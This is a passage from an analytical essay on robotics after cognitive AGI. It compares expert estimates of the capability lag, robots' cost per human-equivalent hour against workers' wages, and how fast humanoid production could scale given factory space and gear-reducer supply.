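His case is strong for factories. Industrial arms have long been more precise and more powerful than human ones, but engineers have had to plan every motion in advance, and planning and installation cost several times as much as the arm. An AI that could see what was happening would remove most of that expense. Machines can often hold the tool for delicate work that people now do with their fingers. Automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from the twisting force, and ultrasonic welders join wires that would otherwise be twisted together by hand. Workers still feed parts to many of these machines, but this takes only coarse handling, which simple grippers can learn. The main exception is fitting bundles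 of wires into products such as cars. No machine yet does the whole job, because the wires bend unpredictably and almost every bundle is different.

Binder's case for construction is less well supported. Much of the heavy work is already mechanised, and he imagines demolition-style robots and boom lifts with arms doing most of the rest. He admits that a rigorous answer would grade each task on a scale from already demonstrated to truly hard, and that he hasn't done this.

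Binder worries most about installation and repair, the last 6%. Breakdowns are irregular, and equipment is often in cramped places and built for a human to reach into. An AI could diagnose the fault, so the hard part is getting a robot to it. A robot pushing hard on a stuck part needs something to brace against, so Binder would clamp the robot to a heavy wheeled base. Stiff cables are a harder problem. He is least confident about work that people do by feel, such as connecting a plug behind a flange or reaching a screw inside a cabinet, because today's grippers can barely sense touch.

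Binder's answer is to reduce the amount of such work. Builders can assemble whole power rooms in a factory and deliver them finished. Repair crews can swap out a failed module and mend it on a bench, as airlines and data centres already do. New factories can use connectors that guide themselves into place. None of this helps with existing buildings and machines. Binder expects owners to scrap some of these and people to go on repairing others.

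He guesses that if engineers had to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of the tasks and could automate a larger share only awkwardly. If they failed at 3%, that would be about a tenth of the manual work. A set of machines that did the other nine tenths well would still count as a general-purpose robot, though it would not make AI self-sufficient. Growth could continue in the meantime, since people freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

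### The last percent of reliability

Timothy Lee's doubts come from watching simpler robots take much longer than he expected. He recalls in Cotra and Lee that Waymo's cars handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Brooks describes a longer history in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. In 1987 he heard his first talk about a self-driving car on a motorway, and in 2012 he first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. As of 2026, Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, and one of them recently left him somewhere other than his house after he spent more than 20 minutes with customer support.

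Small differences in reliability matter because errors accumulate. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.99% of the time will finish it 99% of the time. Noticing and fixing mistakes also helps. If the 99% robot corrected 58% of its errors, as Astra did in the tests by Du and colleagues, it would finish about 65% of jobs. That is still too unreliable for a customer who wants a kitchen cleaned every day, and some errors, such as breaking a plate, cannot be corrected.

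Binder replies that self-driving cars are slow to spread because the software isn't very intelligent. Waymo has to map each new city and adapt its software to it, and a system with human-level understanding would not need to do this. A factory process that runs correctly 99.9% of the time is good enough if an AI can recognise the exceptions and deal with them. Cotra likewise thinks the limits on self-driving cars were mostly cognitive. If both are right, Waymo's history shows how long it took to build a narrow driving intelligence, and is weak evidence about the delay after cognitive AGI.

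Lee's other example is harder to answer in this way. Six years before the debate he visited George Mason University in Virginia, where Starship's wheeled robots delivered lunch to students at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he doesn't think the machines needed a technical breakthrough. He suspects a mixture of reliability, repairs, the human labour needed to look after the robots, and thin profits. A cleverer AI would not remove most of these problems. Starship is therefore the better guide to how fast working robots would spread after cognitive AGI, though it offers little evidence about when the first capable one will appear.

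### Whether bodies or control are the bottleneck

If poor control is what holds robots back, cognitive AGI could make existing robots useful almost immediately. If the hardware is inadequate, someone has to develop better hardware, and physical testing takes time however good the designer is.

Cotra and Lee disagree on this. Cotra observes that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and believes poor control is the main reason they are not very useful. Lee thinks current robot hands are far less capable than human ones, and that the bodies wear out too fast. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has ground down.

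The RoboDojo results support Cotra for simple tasks with grippers. Astra and the specialised systems controlled the same simulated robot, yet DM0.5 put tubes in the rack in most attempts and Astra never did, so the robot's body was good enough and a better controller would have closed the gap. But a simulated arm doesn't wear out, and the benchmark leaves out most heavy or forceful work. Binder notes that teleoperation recordings rarely include forceful work either, so they can't show whether general-purpose bodies can do it.

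Binder points out that weak software also makes the hardware hard to judge, because nobody has much reason to build an excellent robot body that no program can use. He thinks strength and durability are ordinary engineering problems. Industrial arms already lift up to 2,300 kilograms, and manufacturers sell sealed versions for foundries. But Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that the standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, as it was in the 1960s. Cotra says she would want to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand or whether nobody knows how to make one, but no source gives a good answer.

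Control is probably the bottleneck for most factory handling, where arms and grippers already work when people operate them. The robot's body is also a bottleneck for repairs done by touch and for any task that needs fingers to last for years. Binder can treat these tasks as a small group only because the machine-building economy he describes needs almost no cooks or carers.

### Which of these arguments gives a number of years

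Binder gives no figure for the capability lag; the several years he mentions are the time needed to make enough machines. His reasoning would fit a lag of six months as well as one of three years. Second Thoughts estimates "a few years at most", but Newman bases this on intuition. The 2026 experiments don't supply a figure either. General models improved quickly at some tasks and poorly at others, and there were too few comparable models to draw a trend.

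In September 2025, Brooks wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he forecasts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. These are calendar dates that do not assume AGI arrives first, so converting them into a lag requires a date for cognitive AGI. If cognitive AGI arrived in January 2030 and robots with good hands followed in January 2036, the earliest date his forecast allows, the lag would be six years. If cognitive AGI arrived in 2040, his forecast would not imply any lag.

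The six years would shrink to two if cognitive AGI made robotics research three times as fast. Brooks would reject this adjustment. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening the usual cycles, he called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". He thinks new research ideas in any field take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. His examples all come from a time when people did the research, so we can't infer from them how fast it would go with millions of capable AI researchers.

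Some steps would be hard to speed up, though. Reflex wants its robots' wires to survive 20 million bends, and at one bend a second that test takes about 230 days. Engineers can test many wires at once and bend them faster, but if a design fails after six months of testing, they have still lost six months. Delays like these make a capability lag of a few weeks implausible for durable robots, even if Binder is right about everything else, but they don't justify predicting a lag of decades.

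Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years is the clearest number in the debate, but it covers the time from a working prototype to mass deployment. If that stage did not overlap with the capability lag, the two would have to be added together.

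## When a robot becomes cheaper than a worker

Most employers will not replace a worker with a robot until the robot does the same work for less money. Even a cheap robot can cost more per hour than a skilled person if it breaks within weeks, works slowly or needs someone to watch it.

### The cost of an hour's work

Cost parity depends on the robot's cost per human-equivalent hour, which is what an employer pays for the robot to do as much as a person does in an hour:

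Cost per human-equivalent hour = (P/H + M + E + C + S) / v

P is the robot's price, and H is the number of hours it works before it wears out or becomes obsolete. M, E, C and S are the hourly costs of maintenance, energy, computing and human supervision. The robot's speed relative to a person is v. Spoiled work lowers v, since only finished work counts.

A $30,000 robot that works for 10,000 hours costs $3 an hour if everything else is free. Suppose that one supervisor, paid $30 an hour, looks after four robots, and that the robots work at half human speed. Supervision adds $7.50 an hour to each robot, and the slow pace doubles the total to $21 for the work a person does in an hour. If the robot lasts only 500 hours, its purchase price alone comes to $120 for the same work.

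| Working life of a $30,000 robot | Supervision | Speed | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | None | Human speed | $3 |
| 10,000 hours | One person for four robots | Half | $21 |
| 500 hours | None | Human speed | $60 |
| 500 hours | None | Half | $120 |
| 500 hours | One person for four robots | Half | $135 |

The same formula gives the highest price an employer should pay for a robot. If the supervisor earns the worker's wage W and looks after n robots, and other running costs are negligible, the robot costs as much as the worker for the same work when its price is H × W × (v − 1/n). In the example with 10,000 hours, that price is $75,000. If v is smaller than 1/n, the employer would lose money even on a free robot, such as one that worked at 30% of human speed and took up a third of a supervisor's time.

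### Binder's six-week payback

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. Over the 168 hours in a week, it would save about $5,000. He bases the price on cars, which have similar motors, batteries, metal and electronics, and expects humanoids to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make about as many of them as cars. Unitree, a Chinese firm, already sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000.

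This calculation leaves out maintenance, energy, computing and supervision. It also assumes that the robot works at human speed and has useful work to do 24 hours a day, seven days a week. At half speed and with a shared supervisor, as in the example above, the robot would save $7.50 an hour and need 4,000 hours to pay for itself. That is about 24 weeks of continuous work, or nearly two years of 40-hour weeks.

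The payback time also doesn't account for how long the robot lasts. A robot that wears out after 500 hours never repays its price, even at full speed. But Binder's robot only has to last 1,000 hours to break even, and he assumes an AGI would supervise it. Even a payback time ten times as long would be little more than a year, which most investors would accept.

### What companies charge and what their robots do

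Some humanoids are already cheap. Banyan Hill's *Here's What's Holding the $38B Robot Boom Back* (2026), an investment newsletter, lists Unitree's R1 at $4,900 and a model from the Chinese firm AiMOGA at about $41,000. The R1 is about four feet tall and weighs 55 pounds, and its demonstrations consist of running and acrobatics. JPMorgan analysts estimate that a robot ready for warehouse and supply-chain work will cost about $120,000, according to The Daily Upside's *Humanoid Robots Can Outrun Usain Bolt, But Complex Tasks Are Taking Longer*.

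The most detailed accounts come from Agility Robotics, an American firm that had to disclose its finances before going public in November 2026. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives the planned price of its warehouse humanoid, Digit v5, as $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over five years, the total is $400,000. Agility assumes that Digit will work about 120 hours a week, or 31,000 hours over the five years, so each hour would cost about $13. Agility compares this with $30.50 an hour for a worker.

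Agility claims a payback of 1.1 years for its Digit robot. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, notes that this leaves out installation and upkeep. Including them lengthens the payback to about 1.4 years. The robot's speed matters more. If Digit worked half as fast as a person, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $26, and the saving would disappear if the customer needed more than one supervisor for every 13 robots.

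*Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis (Sankar, 2026), finds that the company sold five robots in 2025 for about $210,000 each, close to the planned price, although the buyer was one of its shareholders. The robots' working life is an assumption. Agility reports that its Digits have logged 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but that is only about what its plan expects from two robots. Sankar also found a $2.8 million write-down on a fleet valued at $15.9 million. He suspects that Agility retired older robots before they reached five years, though the company didn't specify what it had written down.

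No customer has tested the 120-hour week with the new model either. Agility Robotics claims in its press release *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* that the robot runs for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge and can work more than 20 hours a day. The first units are due to reach customers in December 2026, according to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. The previous model needed an hour of charging for every two hours of work, which limited it to 112 hours a week.

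Customers also need enough work to keep a robot busy. Agility plans to rent Digit for $8,500 a month, which Sankar calculates is about $49 an hour for a warehouse running one shift. He puts the full cost of warehouse labour at $24 to $28 an hour, so the robot would have to work 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts a day, to match it. At half a person's speed, it would need to work 600 to 700 of the roughly 730 hours in a month. Many warehouses are quiet for part of the year, and improving the robot would not give them more work.

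Evidence on speed is thin and comes mostly from manufacturers. The Chinese firm UBTech told the *Financial Times* that its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). UBTech aims for 80% by 2027. Another Chinese firm, Robotera, reports that its robots at a logistics centre went from handling about 100 parcels an hour to 1,200, the pace of a skilled worker, after six months of adjustment. Huxiu notes that nobody has counted the engineers' time during those months as part of the robots' cost.

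In a trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, Figure's humanoid worked 1,250 hours over 11 months on a single task, loading 90,000 metal parts at about 72 an hour. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on humanoids in car plants, points out that nobody published a worker's time for the same task, so the trial gives some evidence of endurance but none of relative speed. Sometimes speed hardly matters. At a Schaeffler factory, also in South Carolina, Agility's Digit robot feeds parts into an industrial washer, and the company claims that it delivers them faster than the washer can clean them, so a somewhat slower robot would get just as much done.

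Supervision is the least documented cost. Banyan Hill reports that 1X has people take remote control of its home robot when it can't complete a task alone, but gives no figure for how many robots one person can handle. Huxiu found no project that had published all four of its price, working hours, human interventions and actual savings. The ratio of one operator to four robots is therefore only illustrative, and nobody outside these companies can calculate whether any humanoid has reached cost parity with a worker.

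Sales and use of humanoids are still low, which suggests that they are not yet clearly cheaper than workers. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, equal to the rent on about three robots at the planned monthly rate. The founder of LinkerBot, another robotics company, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand are working.

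### Repairs, wear and simpler machines

Timothy Lee accepts that manufacturing costs will fall predictably once production begins to grow, but in Cotra and Lee he argues that rising production won't automatically solve the separate problem of repairs. If his robot with the worn elbow motor runs around the clock for a week and then needs a $2,000 repair, including transport, the repair adds about $12 to the cost of each hour. That is about four times the $3 an hour it costs to buy a $30,000 robot when the price is spread over 10,000 hours. A person can work for decades, and minor injuries such as a cut finger heal by themselves.

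A short working life is less of a problem if the robot is very cheap. A $4,900 machine that lasted 500 hours would cost under $10 an hour, if it could do the job and took little labour to replace. No robot that cheap can yet work a shift.

Lee also thinks that simpler machines will outcompete humanoids, because they last longer and are easier to repair. If a fixed robot costs $2 an hour and needs a tenth of a $30-an-hour worker's time, its total cost is $5 an hour. A humanoid at $21 an hour would be cheaper than the worker but still a bad purchase, because the fixed robot costs much less.

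The main objection is that simple machines need suitable surroundings. Most car plants are built around people's height, reach and walking routes, and Centrum.cz reports that rebuilding them for conventional robots often costs more than the robots. AI would reduce the planning cost, which helps simple machines as well as humanoids. Lee is probably right about new factories, but in old ones a humanoid that needed no building work could be cheaper overall despite costing more per hour. Lee's argument also supports expecting late cost parity only for humanoids, since cheap specialised machines could reach it earlier.

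### Why a capable robot can exist for years before cost parity

A robot that meets the capability standard needs little supervision and works at close to human speed. How much longer cost parity takes depends on price, durability, maintenance and computing.

Better software does little to lower a robot's price or slow its wear. A $200,000 robot that worked at human speed without supervision would have to last about 6,700 hours to match a worker on $30 an hour, or more than 8,000 hours with upkeep at Agility's planned rate, which is over six times as long as the BMW trial. If robots can last 10,000 hours, the first capable one might already be cheap enough for well-paid work. If it is more like the million-dollar prototype Lee imagines and lasts 2,000 hours, it will cost $500 an hour. Reaching $30 would take about four halvings of the cost, or 4 to 16 years at Forethought's guess of one halving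 every one to four years for robot technology, though AI researchers might shorten that.

The price of computing could also delay cost parity. In Robocurve's bottle experiment, even the improved set-up used almost $13 of computing for four minutes of work, or nearly $200 an hour. If computing costs fall tenfold every two years, the rate in *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, the hourly cost would drop to about $20 after two years and $2 after four. A small controller on the robot that used a large model only occasionally would reach those costs sooner.

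Prices fall mainly when factories make more robots, but few customers buy robots while prices are high. According to Sankar, Agility expects to spend about $150,000 on the parts for each Digit at launch, $75,000 once it makes 1,000 a year and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. But it plans to have only about 7,000 in service in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035, an average increase of up to 3,600 a year, so the $30,000 figure is probably a long way off. A surge in demand after AGI could lower costs sooner if suppliers could make enough components.

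Industry-wide forecasts also put low prices several years away. IDTechEx, a market research firm, expects the average humanoid to sell for about $37,000 in 2030, down from $114,700 in 2024. The investment bank William Blair thinks operating costs could fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s if manufacturers reach large scale. No manufacturer has yet achieved these costs in a working robot.

### Rich and poor countries

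Cost parity comes later where wages are lower. Under the assumptions that gave a maximum robot price of $75,000 for a worker on $30 an hour, the maximum for a worker on $5 is $12,500. The cost of robots must halve about 2.6 times (log₂(30/5)) to fall from the first price to the second. At Forethought's pace of one to four years per halving, a country with the lower wage reaches cost parity about 2.6 to 10 years after one with the higher wage.

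The delay could be longer, because some costs don't fall with local wages. An imported robot costs much the same everywhere, and spare parts may take weeks to arrive. Interest is another cost, and the formula leaves it out. At the 12% rate that Sankar assumes for a loan to Agility, a year's interest on a $200,000 robot is $24,000, more than twice what someone on $5 an hour earns in a year of 40-hour weeks. Mechanics would be cheaper in the poorer country, but that makes up for little of the difference.

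Cognitive AGI could change the wages that robots have to undercut. Displaced office workers would push down pay in manual jobs, which would delay cost parity. AI-directed human labour might also be more productive, so a robot would need to be faster to match it. But Binder expects wages to rise at first in the trades needed to build robots, as investors building robot factories compete for construction workers and more people take factory jobs. Robots would then become worth buying in those trades sooner.

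## How fast robots could be manufactured once they work

If robots became much cheaper than workers for most physical jobs, firms would want hundreds of millions of them, but the world currently makes only a few tens of thousands of humanoids a year. The most detailed estimate of how fast output could rise is Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). It considers a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual tasks at a fraction of a worker's cost, demand rises suddenly, and manufacturers can raise as much money as they want. It then examines what else would limit production.

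### Robot output in 2025 and 2026

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this extrapolation, because output is growing from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity rather than work. They trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because customers buy those for inspection and security.

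Humanoid output has kept growing quickly since their report. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and expected over 50,000 for the year. That would be about three times the 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of roughly seven months. According to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), Counterpoint's total for the first nine months passed 38,000, including over 16,000 in the third quarter.

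Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000, for Chinese makers alone, from a Chinese industry alliance. The head of another Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000, but 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, notes that the group did not explain its method. The counts may differ partly because each body defines a sale differently. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sold. Those figures differ by less than 10%, so most of the disagreement must have another cause, such as what counts as a humanoid. At the present pace, a twofold uncertainty amounts to only about seven months of growth.

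The demand shock has not begun. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth in humanoid robot shipments to theme parks, shops and reception desks, and describes factory and warehouse projects as still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Epoch AI found that developers rarely demonstrate a robot handling new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining, the ability that would trigger the shock.

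Forecasts that assume no shock mostly put output at around half a million humanoids a year in 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000, and Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of 446,000 for China alone. Such forecasts go out of date quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected about 28,000 sales in China in 2026. By September, Counterpoint's worldwide count, most of it Chinese, had passed that figure.

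### Earlier surges in demand

Denain and Rivière compare yearly growth before and after six wartime surges to estimate how much a shock speeds up production. A figure of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column shows the second figure divided by the first.

| Surge | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
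| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the highest and lowest cases. The rubber industry grew so fast because it started from almost nothing, and it still took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency.

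They assume that growth in humanoid output slows to a doubling every nine months, so that output reaches about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, when their imagined shock arrives. This fits recent counts, which put output in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 64,000 a year. Doubling every nine months from there, it would reach about 230,000 a year at the end of 2027.

Output that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year. The wartime speed-up raises this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, which multiplies output by 44 to 170 over three years. Denain and Rivière round the result to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

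Wartime production could be too slow or too fast a guide to how quickly robots could be manufactured. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks, so manufacturers would have stronger reasons to solve production problems. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

### Factories and gears

Growth at wartime rates requires factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if cost is not a constraint. A new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, while converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. The West can't count on Chinese imports, since the US government banned some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and related parts in late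 July 2026, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026).

Denain and Rivière estimate the factory space needed from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot plant, which Agility wants to produce 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it reaches 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people could build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, a small workforce for an industry of that size.

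The estimate depends on a target that Agility is far from reaching. Denain and Rivière put RoboFab's present output at 150 to 500 robots a year, and Agility sold only five in 2025. If a building that size never made more than 500 robots a year, making 10 million a year would take about 250 plants the size of the Texas factory. The similarity to car factories makes a higher output per square foot believable, but that figure is still an extrapolation.

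Parts could run out before factory space does. Cameras, batteries and bearings are already made in far larger quantities than robots would need. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, compact gear units that slow a motor's rotation and increase its turning force at the joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière's typical robot has six planetary reducers, used in joints that carry weight, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. It also has four cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, and the 2 million made each year would supply the same number of robots. Torque sensors and precise position sensors would run out at 1.25 million robots a year, and servo motors at about 4.5 million.

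These limits assume that every reducer goes into a humanoid, so the real limits are lower. They also assume a fairly basic robot without dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands of that complexity could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more than triple it. If Brooks is right that skilled work requires something close to a human hand, the first robot would arrive later and production would also be slower.

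Reducer output can grow, though. Makers work to tolerances of micrometres, thousands of times coarser than the nanometre tolerances of chipmaking, and need no clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily and accepting low profits. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold rise by 2030 a reasonable minimum without any shock. If there is a shock, they think output could plausibly rise 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. That range is a judgment, and the industry has never had to grow so fast.

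### Output by the end of 2030

Given these limits, Denain and Rivière conclude that if the shock came at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

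These figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison mainly because factories take time to build. The wartime calculation assumes three years of fast growth, but robot makers would spend much of 2028 building plants. If output stayed flat that year and then multiplied by 3.5 to 5.5 in each of the next two years, it would reach 2.5 to 6 million. The supply of reducers also rules out the top of the wartime range.

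Humanoids are only part of the total. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year, and they think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable because drone makers can expand without purpose-built factories. They expect output of arms to double every 10 to 16 months after a shock, which would raise it from roughly 700,000 a year to between 3 and 8 million a year within three years. In the factories Binder describes, arms and simple grippers do most of the manual work, so the extra arms could matter as much as the humanoids.

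Even 10 million humanoids a year is small beside the billions of people who do physical work, so the time needed to build a large fleet depends on how fast output grows after 2030. The table shows how the fleet would grow if output were running at 5 or 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and doubled every year after that. It leaves out the few million robots made earlier.

| End of year | Total built since 2030, starting from 5 million a year | Total built since 2030, starting from 10 million a year |
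|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 7 million | 14 million |
| 2032 | 22 million | 43 million |
| 2033 | 50 million | 101 million |
| 2034 | 108 million | 216 million |

The fleet reaches 100 million robots between the end of 2033 and late 2034, six to seven years after the shock. If production grew from the clearly achievable rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year, the fleet would reach that size between mid-2035 and mid-2036.

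A robot that lasts 10,000 hours and works 20 hours a day wears out in 500 days. While output doubles every year, most robots ever built are less than 500 days old, so scrapping the rest delays the date the fleet reaches 100 million by only about half a year. Wear matters more after that, because maintaining a fleet of 100 million such robots would take 73 million new ones a year.

### A billion robots a year from car factories

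Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published a far higher estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* in January 2025. He noted that the world makes about 90 million cars a year, or 135 billion kilograms of machinery at 1,500 kilograms each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If car factories switched to robots and produced half as much by weight, they could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks this could happen in under five years.

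The researcher Carl Shulman had made a similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. American industry converted to military production within several years during the Second World War without AI. Shulman expects AI to do better by designing every step and coaching untrained workers. He accepts that hands are the scarcest part of a robot, but thinks they are expensive partly because firms make very few of them, since nobody has had the software to use them.

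Both men measure a factory's capacity by weight, while Denain and Rivière measure it by floor space. By weight, the material in one car is enough for nearly 19 robots, or about nine after Todd's allowance for losses. By floor space, a car factory would make slightly fewer robots than it now makes cars, so converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year instead of 840 million. Floor space is probably the better guide, because a humanoid has dozens of motors and joints to fit and test, and its low weight doesn't reduce that work.

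Reducers are a harder limit for Todd's estimate. Building 840 million humanoids a year, with six planetary reducers each, would take 5 billion reducers a year, about 1,700 times the present output. Denain and Rivière consider at most 30 times the present output plausible within three years. Car factories can supply buildings, workers and assembly lines, but converting them doesn't alone produce reducers. Todd did suggest that some part, such as a sensor, might become the bottleneck.

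A reader who commented on Todd's post went further and expected scaling to take 20 years. The reader argued that car plants depend on nearby suppliers, that a robot's joints are closer to those of medical robots or chip-making equipment, which firms build in small numbers, and that each machine would need slow calibration. Some of this looks too pessimistic now that firms have made humanoids in quantity. Unitree has built about 18,000, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026), and AgiBot about 20,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). But most of these machines don't do the precise work the reader had in mind.

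A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* wrote that wartime production of combat aircraft seemed to rise about tenfold in its first one or two years, then roughly double each year. The commenter guessed that humanoid output could rise about tenfold a year if governments treated robots as the key to winning a war. That is two to three times the growth rate that Denain and Rivière derive, so the estimate depends heavily on which years of the war one uses.

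Todd estimates that growth would be much slower if car factories can't make robots. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 yearly doublings, and Tesla doubled its car output in many years but not 17 in a row. At 30% a year, a pace Todd says many large companies have sustained, the same growth would take 44 years.

### Lee's 10 to 20 years

Timothy Lee estimates 10 to 20 years, while Denain and Rivière's figures imply six to seven. Much of the difference comes from the starting point. Lee counts from the first working prototype, however costly and fragile, so his estimate includes the years engineers spend making it cheap, durable and easy to repair. Denain and Rivière leave those years out because they start when robots are already cheap enough for demand to be almost unlimited.

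Lee's endpoint is also larger, at "100 million or a billion" robots. If output kept doubling every year from Denain and Rivière's 5 to 10 million, the fleet would reach a billion nine to ten years after the shock, close to the lower end of Lee's range.

The other disagreement is about whether today's robots count as a start. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra asked whether, once everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones, it would be right to extrapolate from 1,000 robots in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. On that trend, the total would reach 100 million after about 17 years, well inside Lee's range. Lee replied that such a trend can't predict how long it will take to make robots durable.

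Denain and Rivière begin at 200,000 robots a year because they assume that the makers of today's humanoids can produce the capable ones. If a capable robot needs a very different body, with hands that nobody yet makes in volume, its makers might start at 1,000 a year. Growing from there to 200,000 would take three to four years even at the wartime growth rates. The estimate of six to seven years would become nine to eleven, and the gap between Lee and Epoch AI would nearly close. Cotra's view that poor control is the main problem favours the shorter estimate, since better software could then make existing humanoids capable.

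### What AI and the robots themselves could add

Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out superintelligence and mostly ignore robots that build other robots, though either could make production much faster. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the build-up, and they expect robot labour to matter only after factories have produced the first few waves of machines.

Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the build-up 2 to 10 times as fast as anything in history. That would shorten the six or seven years to between about seven months and three and a half years. Seven months is hard to believe, because a single factory takes at least six months to build in China and the gear makers have to expand before the robot makers can. Three and a half years requires AI to remove about half the delay, for instance by planning construction, finding new suppliers and designing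 joints that need fewer reducers.

Shulman's coached workers would help less with final assembly than at the suppliers that make gears, sensors and machine tools, since Denain and Rivière estimate that fewer than 200,000 builders and operators would be enough for final assembly of 10 million robots a year. Planning rules could also slow construction. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman expects some governments to offer looser rules to attract the factories, and other countries to follow when they see the profits.

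Robots would speed up robot manufacturing more after 2030 than before. In the faster of the two cases above, the fleet passes 10 million during 2031, and some of those robots could work around the clock in reducer plants and on building sites. The fleet might then grow faster than the yearly doubling assumed from that point. Shulman expects the robot population to eventually double within months, while Binder calculates a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy.

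## When machines could keep going without any people

AI could still depend on people even with a hundred million robots at work. For example, if chip plants needed a few thousand human engineers to keep running, the supply of new chips would stop soon after those engineers stopped working. In a post of 5 January 2026, Cotra introduced the term "self-sufficient AI" for the point at which AI no longer depends on people in this way.

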